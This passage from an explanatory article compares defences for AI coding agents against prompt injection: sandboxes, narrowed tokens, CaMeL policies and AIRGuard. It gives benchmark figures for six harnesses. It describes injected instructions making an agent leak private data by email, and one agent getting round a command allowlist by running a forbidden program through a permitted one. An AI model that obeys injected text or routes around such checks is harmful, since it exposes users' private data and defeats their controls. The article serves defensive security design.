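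A sandbox could also make tool annotations more useful. A harness could run every local tool without write or network access at first, and ask the user only if the tool needs more. A search tool correctly labelled read-only would work without a prompt. A delete tool falsely labelled read-only would also start without a prompt, but it would fail when it tried to delete anything. The harness could use the label to explain the failure without giving the tool any extra permissions.

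The harness still has to control where a tool's results go. A tool without network access can read a private file and return its contents to the model, which might then pass them to an email tool. To prevent this, the harness has to check the call to the email tool, for example with a CaMeL policy that tests whether the recipient is allowed to read the data.

### What a sandbox cannot do about remote servers

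The user's operating system controls only the user's machine. If the bakery's agent sends an invoice to a remote translation service, the service can store it, sell it or send it elsewhere. A sandbox can block the connection before the invoice leaves, but it can't control what the service does with the invoice afterwards. A sandbox on the user's machine therefore can't enforce a remote tool's read-only label.

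Blocking the connection is often too crude. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email. An injected instruction can still make the agent put private data in a plausible message, because the sandbox doesn't check who should receive the data. CaMeL can check whether the recipient is one of the data's authorized readers, but it can't control what an authorized recipient then does with the data.

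A narrowed token can limit a remote service in one case, when the service needs data stored elsewhere. If the translation service needs files from the bakery's storage, the bakery can give it a token that only allows it to read one folder. The storage service will then refuse any attempt to change those files or read others. The token doesn't restrict what the translation service does with the files once it has read them.

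### What HarnessSecurity-Bench found

Zhu and colleagues tested built-in protections in six coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They used GLM-5.2 as the model throughout, on 23 programming tasks with planted attacks. In 2,500 trials, they checked separately whether each part of the legitimate task succeeded and whether each intended harm occurred.

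The table compares results with each protection off and on, using only the harnesses that could run both ways.

| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Restricting file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
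| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filtering injected instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each protection was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The results don't show that forbidding known dangerous commands is safer than permitting only known safe ones, because the attacks used to test the list of forbidden commands succeeded less often even without the list.

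Most of the losses under network isolation and read-only mode were unavoidable for those tasks. Of the 162 task checks lost to network isolation, 161 required the network, and 347 of the 367 lost in read-only mode required lasting changes. A developer who asks an agent to repair a program can't also forbid it from changing the program, though read-only mode would interfere much less with a code review.

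The same kind of protection could work in one harness and fail in another. Restricting file paths reduced the attack rate from 100% to 0% in Codex CLI, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. In one Qwen Code trial, the command allowlist blocked a forbidden program, but the agent then ran it through a permitted one. This is the failure of complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and users can't detect it from a setting's name.

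The drop in passed task checks when a project was marked as untrusted came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 trials. The other four harnesses in the comparison still passed every task check.

Many users also don't have these protections turned on. In a wider survey of 40 harnesses, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 31 had a read-only mode, but users had to enable it in 30 of them. The runtime results come from one model in simulated environments, so the percentages may be quite different with other models or in real environments. The failures through unprotected paths are more likely to recur, because the harness itself leaves those paths open.

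### Tasks lost, setup work and trusted components

| Design | Tasks lost | Setup work | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed token | Those that need a right the token lacks | The service must support such tokens, and someone must choose the conditions | The service, its root key and the choice of conditions |
| CaMeL | Potentially many: it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks in *SecureClaw*'s test | Policies for each tool, labels for its output and a different agent loop | The interpreter, the policies, the labels and the privileged model's plan |
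| AIRGuard | Some: completion fell by 4 points on AgentTrap with Sonnet 4.6 and 18 on DTAP-150 with Haiku 4.5 | An adapter for each harness, permission rules and trust labels | The guard, its reading of the user's task and its risk estimates |
| Sandbox | Those that need blocked files or connections | Choosing folders and network access for each tool | The operating system, the settings and the program that starts the tool |

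The figures for lost tasks come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. For tokens, the loss depends almost entirely on how well someone predicts what the task needs. A token limited to one invoice folder works well for a monthly report but would interrupt an agent that has to look for a missing receipt.

The trusted components also fail in different ways. If a storage service's root key leaks, an attacker can issue unrestricted tokens for everything the key protects. In CaMeL, an overly broad policy can permit a data leak even when the interpreter works correctly. The interpreter may also contain bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a language designed for security, because Python features such as reflection are hard to control.

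For local tools, a sandbox is the easiest place to start, because it needs no cooperation from the tool's author and no understanding of the user's request. For remote services that offer them, credentials that permit only the necessary operations give a similar benefit. CaMeL's extra work makes most sense for an agent that must read messages from strangers and also send out private data, such as one that answers a law firm's email. The firm often knows its permitted recipients in advance, which makes the policies easier to write, and one misdirected document may do enough harm to justify leaving some tasks uncompleted.
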